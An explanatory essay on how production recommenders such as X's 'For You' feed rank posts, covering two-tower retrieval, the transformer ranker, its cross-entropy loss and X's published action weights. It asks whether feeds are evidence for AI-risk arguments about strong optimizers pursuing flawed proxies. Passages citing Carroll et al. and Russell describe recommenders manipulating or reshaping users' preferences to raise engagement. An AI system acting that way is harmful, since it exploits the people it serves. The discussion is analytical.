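# Are Production Recommender Systems Strong Optimizers or Short-Sighted Engagement Predictors?

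## What recommenders do and what the dispute is about

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses which items to show a person, and in what order, from far more items than anyone could look through. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. The items are posts, articles and videos on these platforms and products on Amazon. According to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon launched the first large, widely known online recommender in the late 1990s, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social networks did not adopt recommenders until the 2010s. By then, their users could no longer see everything in their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking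 posts, people missed 70% of the posts in their feeds.

People spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook in 2017 and more than a billion a day on YouTube in 2019, according to figures cited by Vendrov and Nixon in an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, though recommenders did not drive all of that time.

Writers on AI risk took an interest in feeds for a different reason. A feed is a learned system with a measurable target, such as clicks or viewing time, that plainly differs from what its users or the public want. Feeds are therefore one of the few places to look for real evidence about what happens when a machine pursues the wrong goal. But people have drawn opposite lessons from them, and much of the disagreement is about how strongly a feed optimizes for its target.

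### One request, from the tap to the list

X, formerly Twitter, published the code of its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The description X (2026) issued with the May version is detailed enough to trace a single request through the system.

When a person opens X, its servers fetch her recent activity and the list of accounts she follows. They collect recent posts by those accounts, along with posts from the rest of the network that a learned similarity search matches to her history. They look up details of each candidate post, such as its text, its author and the length of any video. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from accounts she has blocked or with words she has muted. For each remaining post, a neural network estimates the probability that she will take each of fifteen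 actions, which include liking it, replying to it, reposting it and lingering on it, as well as hostile actions such as blocking the author or reporting the post. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight (negative for the hostile actions) and adds the results into one score. The servers then lower the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjust the scores of posts from accounts she doesn't follow. They sort the posts by score, keep the highest, and run a last check for deleted posts, spam and violent material.

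Other large platforms do much the same. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes the usual sequence as moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking, starting from a pool that can contain billions of items. According to Narayanan, a few hundred remain after candidate generation.

The ranking stack is the whole chain. The ranking model is the trained network in the middle of it, which predicts how likely a person is to take each kind of action on an item. The value formula is the weighted sum. A demotion is a rule or classifier that lowers an item's score or reach for a reason other than predicted engagement. For example, Facebook demotes links to pages that exist mainly to carry advertisements.

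### The terms of the argument

Engagement is a recorded action on one item, such as a click, like, reply, share or long view. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, uses the word only for such actions, not for totals like time spent in the app. Platforms rely on engagement because they get some evidence of it almost immediately from every item they show. A company may care more about advertising revenue or loyal users, but Narayanan points out that it has no good way to link the choice of a single post to either.

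So engagement is a proxy, a measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of what they really want. Cunningham compares it to buying apples by their looks, which would fill the shops with handsome apples that have little taste. The proxy is useful because looks and taste are somewhat correlated, but looks become a worse guide to taste when growers breed for looks alone.

Retention means whether people keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by counting daily active users. Someone who likes forty posts on Monday and deletes the app on Tuesday was highly engaged but not retained. According to Cunningham, the leaders of these companies care most about retention and would give up a good deal of engagement for it. Individual teams often pursue engagement anyway, mainly because it is easier to measure.

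A system is myopic if its makers train or score it only on the immediate response to an item. Suppose a person taps a headline that withholds the key fact, finds nothing behind it and leaves annoyed. A myopic click predictor counts the tap as a success and doesn't account for the annoyance, even if it makes the person less likely to return next week. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains a system to choose actions that raise a total reward summed over time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training over a long horizon gives a recommender a direct incentive to manipulate people, for example by shifting their tastes toward things that are easier to supply. Some researchers have proposed myopic systems to avoid this, but an earlier version of the paper, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference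 Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), warns that even a myopic system can shift preferences systematically and for the worse.

Optimization power is how far a system pushes outcomes into the rare, high-scoring part of what was possible, and it is usually measured in bits. A tenant who takes the best of three flats exerts little of it, while one who finds the best of ten thousand exerts much more, because a random pick would almost never do as well. She would get much less out of searching the ten thousand if she had poor information about them, such as blurry photographs.

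A strong optimizer searches a wide range of actions, including indirect ones, and reliably finds extreme solutions for its objective. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a range of systems that control a room's temperature. An ordinary thermostat switches the heating on and off, and a cleverer one might also operate the windows. A system much further along the range keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing its owner's culture and building a mining empire. A feed that only reorders posts looks closer to the ordinary thermostat. A strong optimizer for viewing time would also search for ways to make people lonelier, if lonely people watch more. A system can also have great optimization power over a narrow set of actions. For example, a chess program finds extremely rare good moves, but its options don't include distracting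 its opponent.

### The claim at stake

Feeds are supposed to provide evidence about the claim that a strong optimizer with a slightly wrong objective leads to disaster. People who write down an objective nearly always leave out something they care about. A weak system that pursues the incomplete objective does limited damage, but a strong one keeps sacrificing the omitted thing for small gains on the stated objective, until none of that thing remains.

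*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), which mentions engagement-based ranking in its introduction, models this mathematically. In the model, a person gives a robot a proxy that covers only part of what the person values, and the robot optimizes that proxy forever. The main result identifies conditions under which this eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. The result depends on the proxy staying fixed and on optimization going far enough to reach that point. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the person regularly update the proxy based on the current state, and companies that run feeds do change their proxies.

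Grace doubts the informal version for two reasons. First, useful machines may be what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make some outcome more likely without searching for new ways to reach it. Second, a small error in a machine's values may be survivable, since people's values also differ, though nobody knows how small the error would have to be. Few people dispute that feeds have a flawed objective, but they could be evidence on both points only if they are strong optimizers.

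### Warning, reassurance, or neither

People who cite feeds as a warning start with the scale of the effort. Vendrov and Nixon describe "one of the most powerful optimization processes in the world", with thousands of engineers and a significant fraction of global computing power applied to metrics only weakly correlated with what users care about. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that the systems can go wrong while working as designed, because the signals they use diverge from what people value. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argues that the algorithm changes its users to make them more predictable. There is decent evidence that the signals and users' values diverge. Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values and compared the answers with the posts in each person's feeds, as described in Stanford HAI's *Your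 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026). Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. This shows a gap between the proxy and users' values, but it does not establish serious harm. In 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note to their piece conceding that the evidence tying concrete harms to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

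The same facts can also be read as reassuring. If recommenders are powerful optimizers with a wrong objective, they have run for years on billions of people without an obvious catastrophe. That is real evidence against sudden and total failure, but much weaker evidence against slow, diffuse failure. People have also noticed the objective misfiring and changed it. *What are you optimizing for?* (2021) collects cases in which companies modified working recommenders for the sake of diversity, fairness, well-being or factual accuracy. But companies judge most changes by A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions and compare the results. Narayanan observes that such a test cannot detect damage to something shared, like a country's politics, because the comparison group suffers it too.

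A more deflationary view is that feeds are too weak a case to count for either side. On this view, a recommender only predicts which item a person is most likely to respond to now, and does not plan ahead. Cunningham says that in many cases the best predictors of whether someone will engage with an item are simply how often that person has engaged with similar items and how often others have engaged with this one. The predictions are also not very good. By Narayanan's figures, people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. If recommenders only make such predictions, the harms of social media are evidence about the effects of crude targets at enormous scale. We could then learn nothing about strong optimizers from civilization's survival, because nobody has yet run one on a feed. Whether recommenders do only this depends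 a good deal on what one counts as the system.

### Four things that "the algorithm" can mean

Narayanan uses "the algorithm" to mean the whole suite of programs behind a feed. Other writers mean the neural network alone, the company, or social media in general. YouTube's history shows how much the choice of meaning matters. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualized, spread across the site. YouTube then switched to ranking by expected watch time. Cunningham reports that clicks fell at first and retention rose in the long run.

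In the narrowest sense, "the algorithm" is the ranking model. In a case like this, it estimates the probability that a particular person will click on a particular video. It does not design thumbnails or choose what people upload.

The ranking stack turns those estimates into a list, applying any filters and demotions the engineers have added. It can only show a video, hide it, or move it up or down.

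The stack and the company that tunes it can together do things that a myopic click predictor cannot. People at YouTube could see the clickbait, decide that clicks were the wrong target, and accept a short-term loss for a long-term gain. A company can change any part of the stack, judge the change by retention, and redesign the app around it. But this process is slow. Narayanan notes that a six-month A/B test is too slow for most decisions, so companies don't measure the longer-run effects of most changes.

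Finally, the wider system includes the creators who supply the items and the users whose reactions become the next round of training data. Creators made the clickbait. Many thousands of them tried out images and could see which ones got views, and together they explored far more possibilities than any ranking model does. But they had no common plan, and each wanted their own audience. Narayanan thinks many of the problems people blame on either the algorithm or human nature emerge from the interaction between the two.

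"The algorithm" may well optimize more strongly in one of these senses than in another. Vendrov and Nixon count the engineers, so the powerful process they describe is the company together with its stack. People who call feeds short-sighted predictors usually mean the ranking model, so both views could be right. Separating the layers also changes the reassuring reading, because it was the company that corrected the stack in 2012. If the company's own target is wrong, the correction has to come from outside the company, from users who leave or from advertisers, journalists or regulators.

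## How a ranking model predicts engagement

The argument that feeds are short-sighted is mostly about the ranking model, so it depends largely on what engineers train that model to do. In X's published code, for example, the two main learned parts are both called Phoenix. One searches for posts by accounts a person doesn't follow, and the other predicts what that person would do with each post.

Published code is imperfect evidence, though, and it is better evidence about the design than about anyone's feed on a particular day. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, point out that outsiders cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. They traced X's older repository, last updated in September 2025, and found 13 places where live code depended on something X had not released, including the ranking models. They did not audit the rewritten repository of 2026, which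 includes a small working copy of Phoenix. *Phoenix*, the document that comes with this copy, describes the code as representative of the internal model, apart from some optimizations for scale. The internal model is larger, and X keeps changing the system around it. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, counts 211 files in a single update of December 2026.

### Finding candidates

Posts from followed accounts need no prediction at this stage. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those by accounts the person has chosen to follow.

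Posts by strangers are harder, because there are millions of them and a large network could not examine each one every time someone opens the app. X uses a two-tower model, which consists of two networks that work separately. One turns a person's details and recent activity into a list of numbers, or vector. The other turns each post into a vector of the same length. The system then scores each post by the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results:

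$$s(u,i) = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}_i = \sum_k u_k v_{ik}$$

Suppose the vectors had only two entries and the user's vector was (0.8, 0.6). A post at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, one at (1, 0) would score 0.80, and one at (−0.6, 0.8) would score zero. Nobody assigns a meaning to the entries. Training typically adjusts the vectors until each person's vector is close to those of the posts they engage with and far from those of other posts.

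The towers are separate for speed. X can compute the post vectors in advance, so each request only requires computing the person's vector and finding the post vectors nearest to it. But the model must fit everything it has learned about the person into that one vector before comparing it with any post.

The public copy includes a demonstration with an example user who has liked and lingered on three posts, about American football, basketball and ice hockey. The program searches about 537,000 sports posts from a six-hour window and returns the 200 with the highest dot products. In production, according to *Phoenix*, this stage narrows millions of posts to thousands or hundreds.

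Other retrieval methods can run alongside this one. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's older system merged about 35 sources of posts from outside a person's network and ended up with about 1,700 candidates in total. One of its tools, SimClusters, sorted about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. Whatever the method, a post that retrieval misses cannot appear, even if the ranking model would have scored it highly.

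### From a history to probabilities

The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer processes a sequence of entries and lets each entry draw on information from others, an operation called attention. The sequence starts with the person and continues with her recent history. Each history entry records a post, its author, what she did with the post and which part of the app she was in. The candidate posts come last, with the same information except for her actions, which the model has to predict. The public copy handles 127 history entries and 64 candidates at a time.

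X describes the model as based on Grok, the language model made by its sister company xAI, but in the public copy only the architecture comes from Grok. The ranking model doesn't read the post's text. It receives identification numbers for the post and its author and looks up learned vectors for each. There are too many posts for each to have its own row in the table of vectors, so two fixed formulas, called hash functions, assign every post to two of a million rows. Many posts share one row with another post, but few share both. The model learns these vectors from who engaged with the post and how people respond to its author. Separate classifiers check the content for spam and policy violations.

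One person's action can therefore change the forecasts for other people. If several users report a post, training adjusts the shared vectors and raises the predicted chance that a user with similar habits will report it. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), relays an explanation from comments in X's code that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly. Reports count toward ranking only if the post reached the person in the home feed. A crowd that follows a link to a post and reports it together should have much less effect.

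For each candidate, the transformer produces one raw number $z_a$ per action. The logistic function turns a raw number into a probability:

$$p_a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_a}}$$

A raw number of zero gives 50%, and a raw number of −4 gives about 1.8%. The actions aren't mutually exclusive, since a person can like a post, reply to it and follow its author. The list of predictions has grown. X's documentation in May listed fifteen, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the code released in August, counts about sixty. Some are durations, such as how many seconds a person will spend looking at a post.

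Older rankers depended more on facts that engineers had selected and computed in advance. X's previous ranking model used inputs such as the author's verification status and a reputation score. X now claims to have removed every hand-made feature, so the transformer has to find useful patterns in the raw history.

### What the loss rewards

To train a model like this, a program takes records of posts that people have already seen, has the model forecast each person's response, and compares the forecast with what happened. The loss is a single number for how bad the forecasts were. The program repeatedly adjusts the model to make it smaller. *Phoenix* doesn't name its loss, but engineers usually train outputs of this form with binary cross-entropy:

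$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,i)}\sum_a \big[\,y_a \log p_a + (1-y_a)\log(1-p_a)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a person and her history, $i$ is a post she saw, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers in the model. The label $y_a$ is 1 if she took action $a$ and 0 if she didn't, and $p_a$ is the model's predicted probability that she would. When she likes a post, the loss from the prediction for that action is $-\log p$, which is small if the predicted probability was high and large if it was close to zero.

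If people like a certain kind of post 2% of the time, a model that always predicts 10% for such posts has an average log loss of 0.149. Predicting 0.2% gives a loss of 0.126, and predicting the correct 2% gives 0.098, the lowest possible. For any true rate, the loss is lowest when the prediction matches that rate, so exaggerating how much people will like a post makes the loss worse.

The loss also treats all actions alike, so correctly predicting a report reduces it in the same way as correctly predicting a like. Likes count as good and reports as bad only because of the weights people attach to the predictions afterwards. For durations, training typically penalizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual number of seconds, which again rewards only accuracy.

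For a similar reason, the model gives a video no credit for the engagement it leads to later. Suppose one viewer in twenty likes the first episode of a series, and those who do often watch the next thirty episodes. The training target for a like on the first episode is still 5%, the same as for a forgettable clip with the same like rate. The thirty later viewings appear in the data as separate records, each with its own forecast and label, and no term in the loss connects them to the decision to show the first episode. Myopia can therefore work against good material as well as in favor of clickbait.

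The derivative of the loss makes this more precise. For one action on one post, its slope with respect to the raw output is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_a} = p_a - y_a$$

If the model forecast a 5% chance that the viewer would like the episode and she did, the slope is −0.95, and training pushes the raw output up. If she didn't, the slope is 0.05, and training pushes the output down slightly. The formula includes only the forecast and the immediate response, so whether she came back the next day doesn't affect the slope.

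Reinforcement learning has a different target. It adjusts a system to increase

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a number, usually a little below 1, that discounts later rewards. The subscript on the expectation marks the important difference: the system's own choices affect what happens next, and training takes account of that. An item that brings a viewer back tomorrow can therefore earn credit today. In the cross-entropy loss, the records are fixed during each training step. Changing $\theta$ changes the forecasts about those records but cannot change what people did.

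Some of the predicted actions, such as following an author, matter for the future, and engineers can give them large weights for that reason. The foresight comes from the engineers, since the model only estimates how likely a follow is.

X also trains Phoenix continuously on live data. This keeps its predictions current but doesn't extend their time horizon, because each label still records one person's response to one post. However, the posts the feed shows today generate the data for later training, and the loss function alone doesn't show what effects this feedback loop could have over time.

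### Scoring each post alone

Attention would normally let candidates influence each other's scores. X blocks this with a mask, a table that determines which entries may draw on which. The model scores each candidate using the person's details, her history and the candidate's own information, but nothing about the other candidates. X calls this candidate isolation, and it means a post's score doesn't depend on which other posts are scored with it.

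The main benefits are that scores are consistent and X can reuse them. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes after a request. If the person refreshes within that time and at least 500 are available, the system can skip the usual retrieval and scoring.

The model scores each post separately, but a user's response to a post can depend on the others in the feed. Suppose ten accounts post the same clip of a goal, and the model gives each a 6% chance of a like from a user. If the feed showed all ten in a row, she would probably be less likely to like the tenth. The model cannot account for this, because her history contains only what she did before the request. It also cannot score a dull post higher for setting up a good one. X handles some of these problems after scoring, with separate rules against repetition.

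Scoring each post in isolation also makes it easy to choose a list. There are more than $10^{104}$ ways to fill 35 slots in order from 1,000 candidates. A system that accounted for combinations would have to search that space, but one that treats posts as independent only has to compute 1,000 scores and sort them. The ranking model therefore does no planning over sequences, not even within one screen of posts. This is narrower than ordinary myopia, because a myopic system could still search for the list that gets the most likes right now.

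### How good the forecasts are

A model's forecasts can be good even when engagement rates are low. If it gives each of a thousand posts a 1% chance of a like and the person likes ten of them, its forecasts were calibrated, meaning correct on average. The model also needs to distinguish between posts, because predicting the average rate for every post would be perfectly calibrated but provide no basis for ranking them.

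The share of correct yes-or-no guesses is also an unhelpful measure. Antipov writes that the average predicted probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. If people like one post in a hundred, they report fewer than one in a hundred thousand. A model that always predicted no report would be right more than 99.999% of the time but would have learned nothing about reports. A better measure compares the model's loss with the loss from always forecasting the average rate. In the earlier example, always forecasting 2% gave a loss of 0.098, so a model with a loss of 0.049 would have removed half of the uncertainty. *Phoenix* gives no such figure for X's model, and companies more often publish the change in viewing time after launching a new model.

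If Cunningham is right about the value of past engagement rates, simple methods should predict engagement fairly well. Suppose the average post has a 1% chance of a like, one person's odds of liking a post are three times the average, and one post's odds of being liked are four times the average. Multiplying the average odds by both factors gives a forecast of about 11%, without any information about the post's subject or the person's interests. Adding the person's past rate of liking posts by the same author would improve the forecast further.

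Bekavac and Mayer cite a replication effort that supports the same conclusion. Researchers managed to reproduce 12 neural recommenders published at prestigious conferences between 2015 and 2018, and simple baselines beat 11 of them. This suggests that a network's complexity is weak evidence that it understands people deeply. It doesn't show that Phoenix is no better than a table of averages, because the reproduced recommenders were academic models, generally much smaller than those in production. But Phoenix may use much of its capacity to reconstruct rates that engineers used to supply directly.

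### Whether scale changes the objective

The basic method predates the current generation of models. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues at Google described a ranker for YouTube's suggestions of what to watch next. It used a single network to predict clicks, watch time, likes and dismissals, with cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no actions and squared-error loss for quantities. A small additional network estimated how much a video's position on the screen affected clicks, to separate that effect from the video's appeal.

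Since then, companies have borrowed heavily from language models. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) describes generative recommenders, including Meta's HSTU architecture. They treat a person's history as a sequence of items and actions, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. In retrieval, the model predicts the next item. In ranking, it is given the item and predicts the type of engagement. Both are forms of next-token prediction, with a loss such as

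$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(s_{t+1}\mid s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the entry at position $t$. This is cross-entropy again, with a choice among many possible entries in place of a yes or no.

YouTube's version is *PLUM* (2025), which adapts a pre-trained language model. It represents each video by a semantic ID, a short string of codes, and similar videos tend to share some of these codes. YouTube first trains the language model further on user behavior and on text that gives the codes meaning, then fine-tunes it to generate the IDs of suitable videos. YouTube has launched PLUM for retrieval, and the paper lists ranking as future work. Such a model can use information about a video's content, which identification numbers alone don't provide.

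None of this lengthens the prediction horizon by itself, and X provides a small example. In December 2024, according to Bekavac and Mayer, Elon Musk announced that X had increased the number of parameters in one part of its recommender tenfold and tripled the training compute. The ranking model in the 2025 repository predicted fifteen kinds of engagement on one post. The transformer that X documented in May 2026 also predicted fifteen, so the prediction task remained much the same after X replaced the network.

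More accurate predictions improve the feed's results. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidates have a 10% chance of a like and the other 90 have a 1% chance. A feed of ten posts picked at random would get 0.19 likes on average. A model that finds five of the good posts and fills the other places with weak ones would get 0.55, and a perfect model would get 1.0. Greater accuracy therefore makes the feed better at maximizing the same target, so any flaw in the target matters more. The gains are limited, because even a perfect model cannot raise a post's chance of a like from 10% to 50%, and some of what people do depends on things that no history reveals, such as whether the phone rings.

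A large sequence model that predicts a user's whole history well has learned something about how people's behavior changes after they see certain items. Engineers could use it to simulate several possible futures and choose the item that leads to the best one. An ordinary ranker doesn't do this, since it predicts only the response to the next item, but a better sequence model would make such a planner easier to build.

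OneRec, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, departs further from the recipe by replacing separate retrieval and ranking with a single generative model. As *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) explains, it generates the list for a whole session, so it can choose each video in light of the others instead of scoring each one separately. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a 1.6% increase in watch time on Kuaishou's main feed. By the time of the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the system handled a quarter of requests across the company's two apps and had raised time spent in them by 0.54% and 1.24%.

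Those gains are valuable for a company with hundreds of millions of daily users, but modest for replacing the entire pipeline. We cannot use them to isolate the effect of scale, because OneRec changed the architecture, the unit of choice and the training together. *GR-LLMs* (2025), another survey, notes that end-to-end recommenders often add further training stages to improve their ranking. OneRec's added stages reward the model for lists that score well, so it is then no longer trained purely to predict.

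## How hand-set weights turn predictions into a ranking

A set of forecasts is not yet a ranking. One post may be more likely to get a like and another more likely to get a reply, and someone has to decide how much a likely reply is worth compared with a likely like. On most large platforms, staff make that decision when they set the weights in the value formula:

$$\text{score}(x,i)=\sum_a w_a\,p_a(x,i)$$

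Here $p_a(x,i)$ is the predicted probability that person $x$ will take action $a$ on post $i$, and $w_a$ is the weight on that action. For durations, $p_a(x,i)$ is the predicted number of seconds instead. Training produces the predictions, while engineers can edit the weights directly.

X kept this step when it rebuilt the rest of its system. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, the May 2026 code still contains the engineer-tuned sum, with 22 weighted actions.

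### The weights X published

On 13 August 2026, X released the weights themselves. These are the main ones listed in *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026).

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
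| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

According to Antipov, X's developers clarified in the code on 14 August that the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have already taken it. A post's 10,000 existing likes therefore add nothing directly to its score. They matter only if they raise the predicted probability that the next viewer will like the post. Many people misread the weights. Some claimed that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468, and Social Media Today described replies and quotes as worth about five points per action.

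The weights also reflect two things at once, how much X values an action and how often people take it. If $\bar p_a$ is the average predicted probability of an action and $v_a$ is the value X attaches to it, the weight can be written as

$$w_a=\frac{v_a}{\bar p_a},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad w_a\,p_a=v_a\,\frac{p_a}{\bar p_a}$$

Each term then depends on how a post's forecast compares with the average for that action. Suppose the average chance of a like were 2% and the average chance of a copied link were 0.05%. Weights of 0.5 and 20 would imply a value of 0.01 for both actions, and the fortyfold difference between the weights would come entirely from rarity. X hasn't published the averages, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of a weight reflects an action's rarity and how much reflects its value.

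The negative weight on reports is 468 times as large as the weight on likes, but reports are less than a thousandth as likely. On average, the report term therefore subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

### A worked example

Suppose the ranking model has scored two posts for the same person. Post A is a useful explanation of a topic she follows, and Post B is meant to provoke. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights are from August 2026.

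| Action | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.100 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.0005 | −0.022 | 0.002 | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.00002 | −0.005 | 0.0001 | −0.023 |
| **Total** | | | **0.044** | | **0.025** |

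Post A ranks higher. Without the two negative terms, Post B would win by 0.135 to 0.070, because she is four times as likely to reply to it. Post B loses only because it has a slightly higher predicted chance of two rare reactions that the formula penalizes.

The large negative weights make the score sensitive to small prediction errors. If the model overestimated the chance of a report by one in ten thousand, the post would lose 0.023 points, the same as if its predicted chance of a like fell by almost five percentage points. Reports are also among the actions with the fewest examples to learn from, so they are among the hardest to predict accurately.

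A small weight can also have a large effect on the score. The example leaves out viewing time, which has a weight of only 0.004 per second. If the model's output is in ordinary seconds, a forecast of eleven seconds adds 0.044, as much as Post A's entire score. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such arithmetic as an exchange rate, because the contribution also depends on how the model normalizes its output and how its forecasts are distributed.

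A weight's effect on the ranking also depends on the quality of the forecast it multiplies. If a model predicted the same viewing time for every post, the weight on viewing time would not change their order. In October 2026, Musk said X was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Better forecasts of viewing time would give it more influence on the feed even if its weight stayed the same.

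### How the weights move

Twitter published an earlier set of weights in 2023, before the company became X. Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author then engages with. Negative feedback had a weight of −74 and a report had −369. The negative-feedback term combined requests to see less of something with mutes and blocks, which X now weights separately.

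Under those weights, Post B would have ranked first. With the same invented probabilities, and leaving out copied links and author engagement, Post A scores 0.048 and Post B scores 0.100. The difference comes mainly from replies, each of which was worth 27 likes in 2023 and ten in August 2026. Editing the weights can therefore reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions for the same person don't change.

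Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the 2023 release. In *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, Solomon Messing said some people had mistaken a search tool's parameters for the home feed's weights. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reports that Twitter's engineers then replaced the weights they had first disclosed, which they said were left over from Jack Dorsey's time at the company. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms tweak these weights frequently, so a published table is useful only if the company keeps it up to date.

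The 2026 weights have also changed. People who follow the repository report that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October, with each step exactly 10%. It then reached −53.07 in early November and −55.72 by early December, and the last step was almost exactly 5%. These round percentages suggest that a person adjusted the weight, though an automated procedure could also change it in fixed steps.

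If nothing else had changed, this increase would have lowered Post B's score from 0.025 to almost zero and left Post A's at 0.037. But the weight on a like reportedly rose too, from 0.5 to 0.708. Only the ratios between weights affect how the sum ranks posts, since doubling every weight would double every score and keep the order the same. "Not interested" weighed as much as 86.4 likes in August and 78.7 in December, so it became weaker relative to likes. It became stronger relative to copied links, whose weight stayed at 20. The weight on a click reportedly fell from 0.4 to 0.274 over the same period, while the weights on reports, mutes and blocks didn't change.

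X explained one change in more detail. In July 2026, Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* reported a "small tweak" to favor people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said the reply section had felt like a battleground full of strangers. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code adds 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20, when the post is original and its author and the viewer follow each other.

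Bier later described this as a remedy for ragebait, meaning posts designed to make people angry. He was responding to *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the published form of the survey of 715 X users. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) explains that replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions in the study, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and replies seemed to have a greater effect on the feed than more common actions did. The researchers collected their data in autumn 2024. If the reply weight was still close to its 2023 level, it could explain much of the pattern, although the study was observational and did not vary the weights.

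Bier agreed that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, and said a "15x boost" for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code shows a fourfold increase, from 5 to 20, so "15x" probably refers to the added 15. Bier didn't define ragebait or provide data, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The mechanism is plausible, though. If Post A comes from a mutual follow and Post B from a stranger, the change raises Post A from 0.044 to 0.119 and leaves Post B at 0.025. Strangers' provocations keep the same scores, but more of the friends' posts now rank above them. If both posts come from mutual follows, however, Post B outranks Post A by 0.325 to 0.119, so the change also favors arguments among friends.

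### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

The effects that a change of weights can have are better documented at Facebook, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, released thousands of internal documents in 2021. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He presented the change as good for people's well-being and expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

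Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff hoped to reverse the trend. The company measured its success with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The feed favored posts that the models predicted would produce these interactions.

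A family photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a significant comment would score 0.40 before any multiplier. A political quarrel with a 4% chance of a like, a 3% chance of an angry reaction and a 3% chance of a significant comment would score 1.09. A long insult and a long message of congratulation could count equally, because the weights depended on the type of interaction, not its tone.

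Facebook began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in the *Washington Post*. An employee warned at the time that favoring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news.

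Hagey and Horwitz also report that Facebook researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the party's posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative, and blamed the new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive material was doing best.

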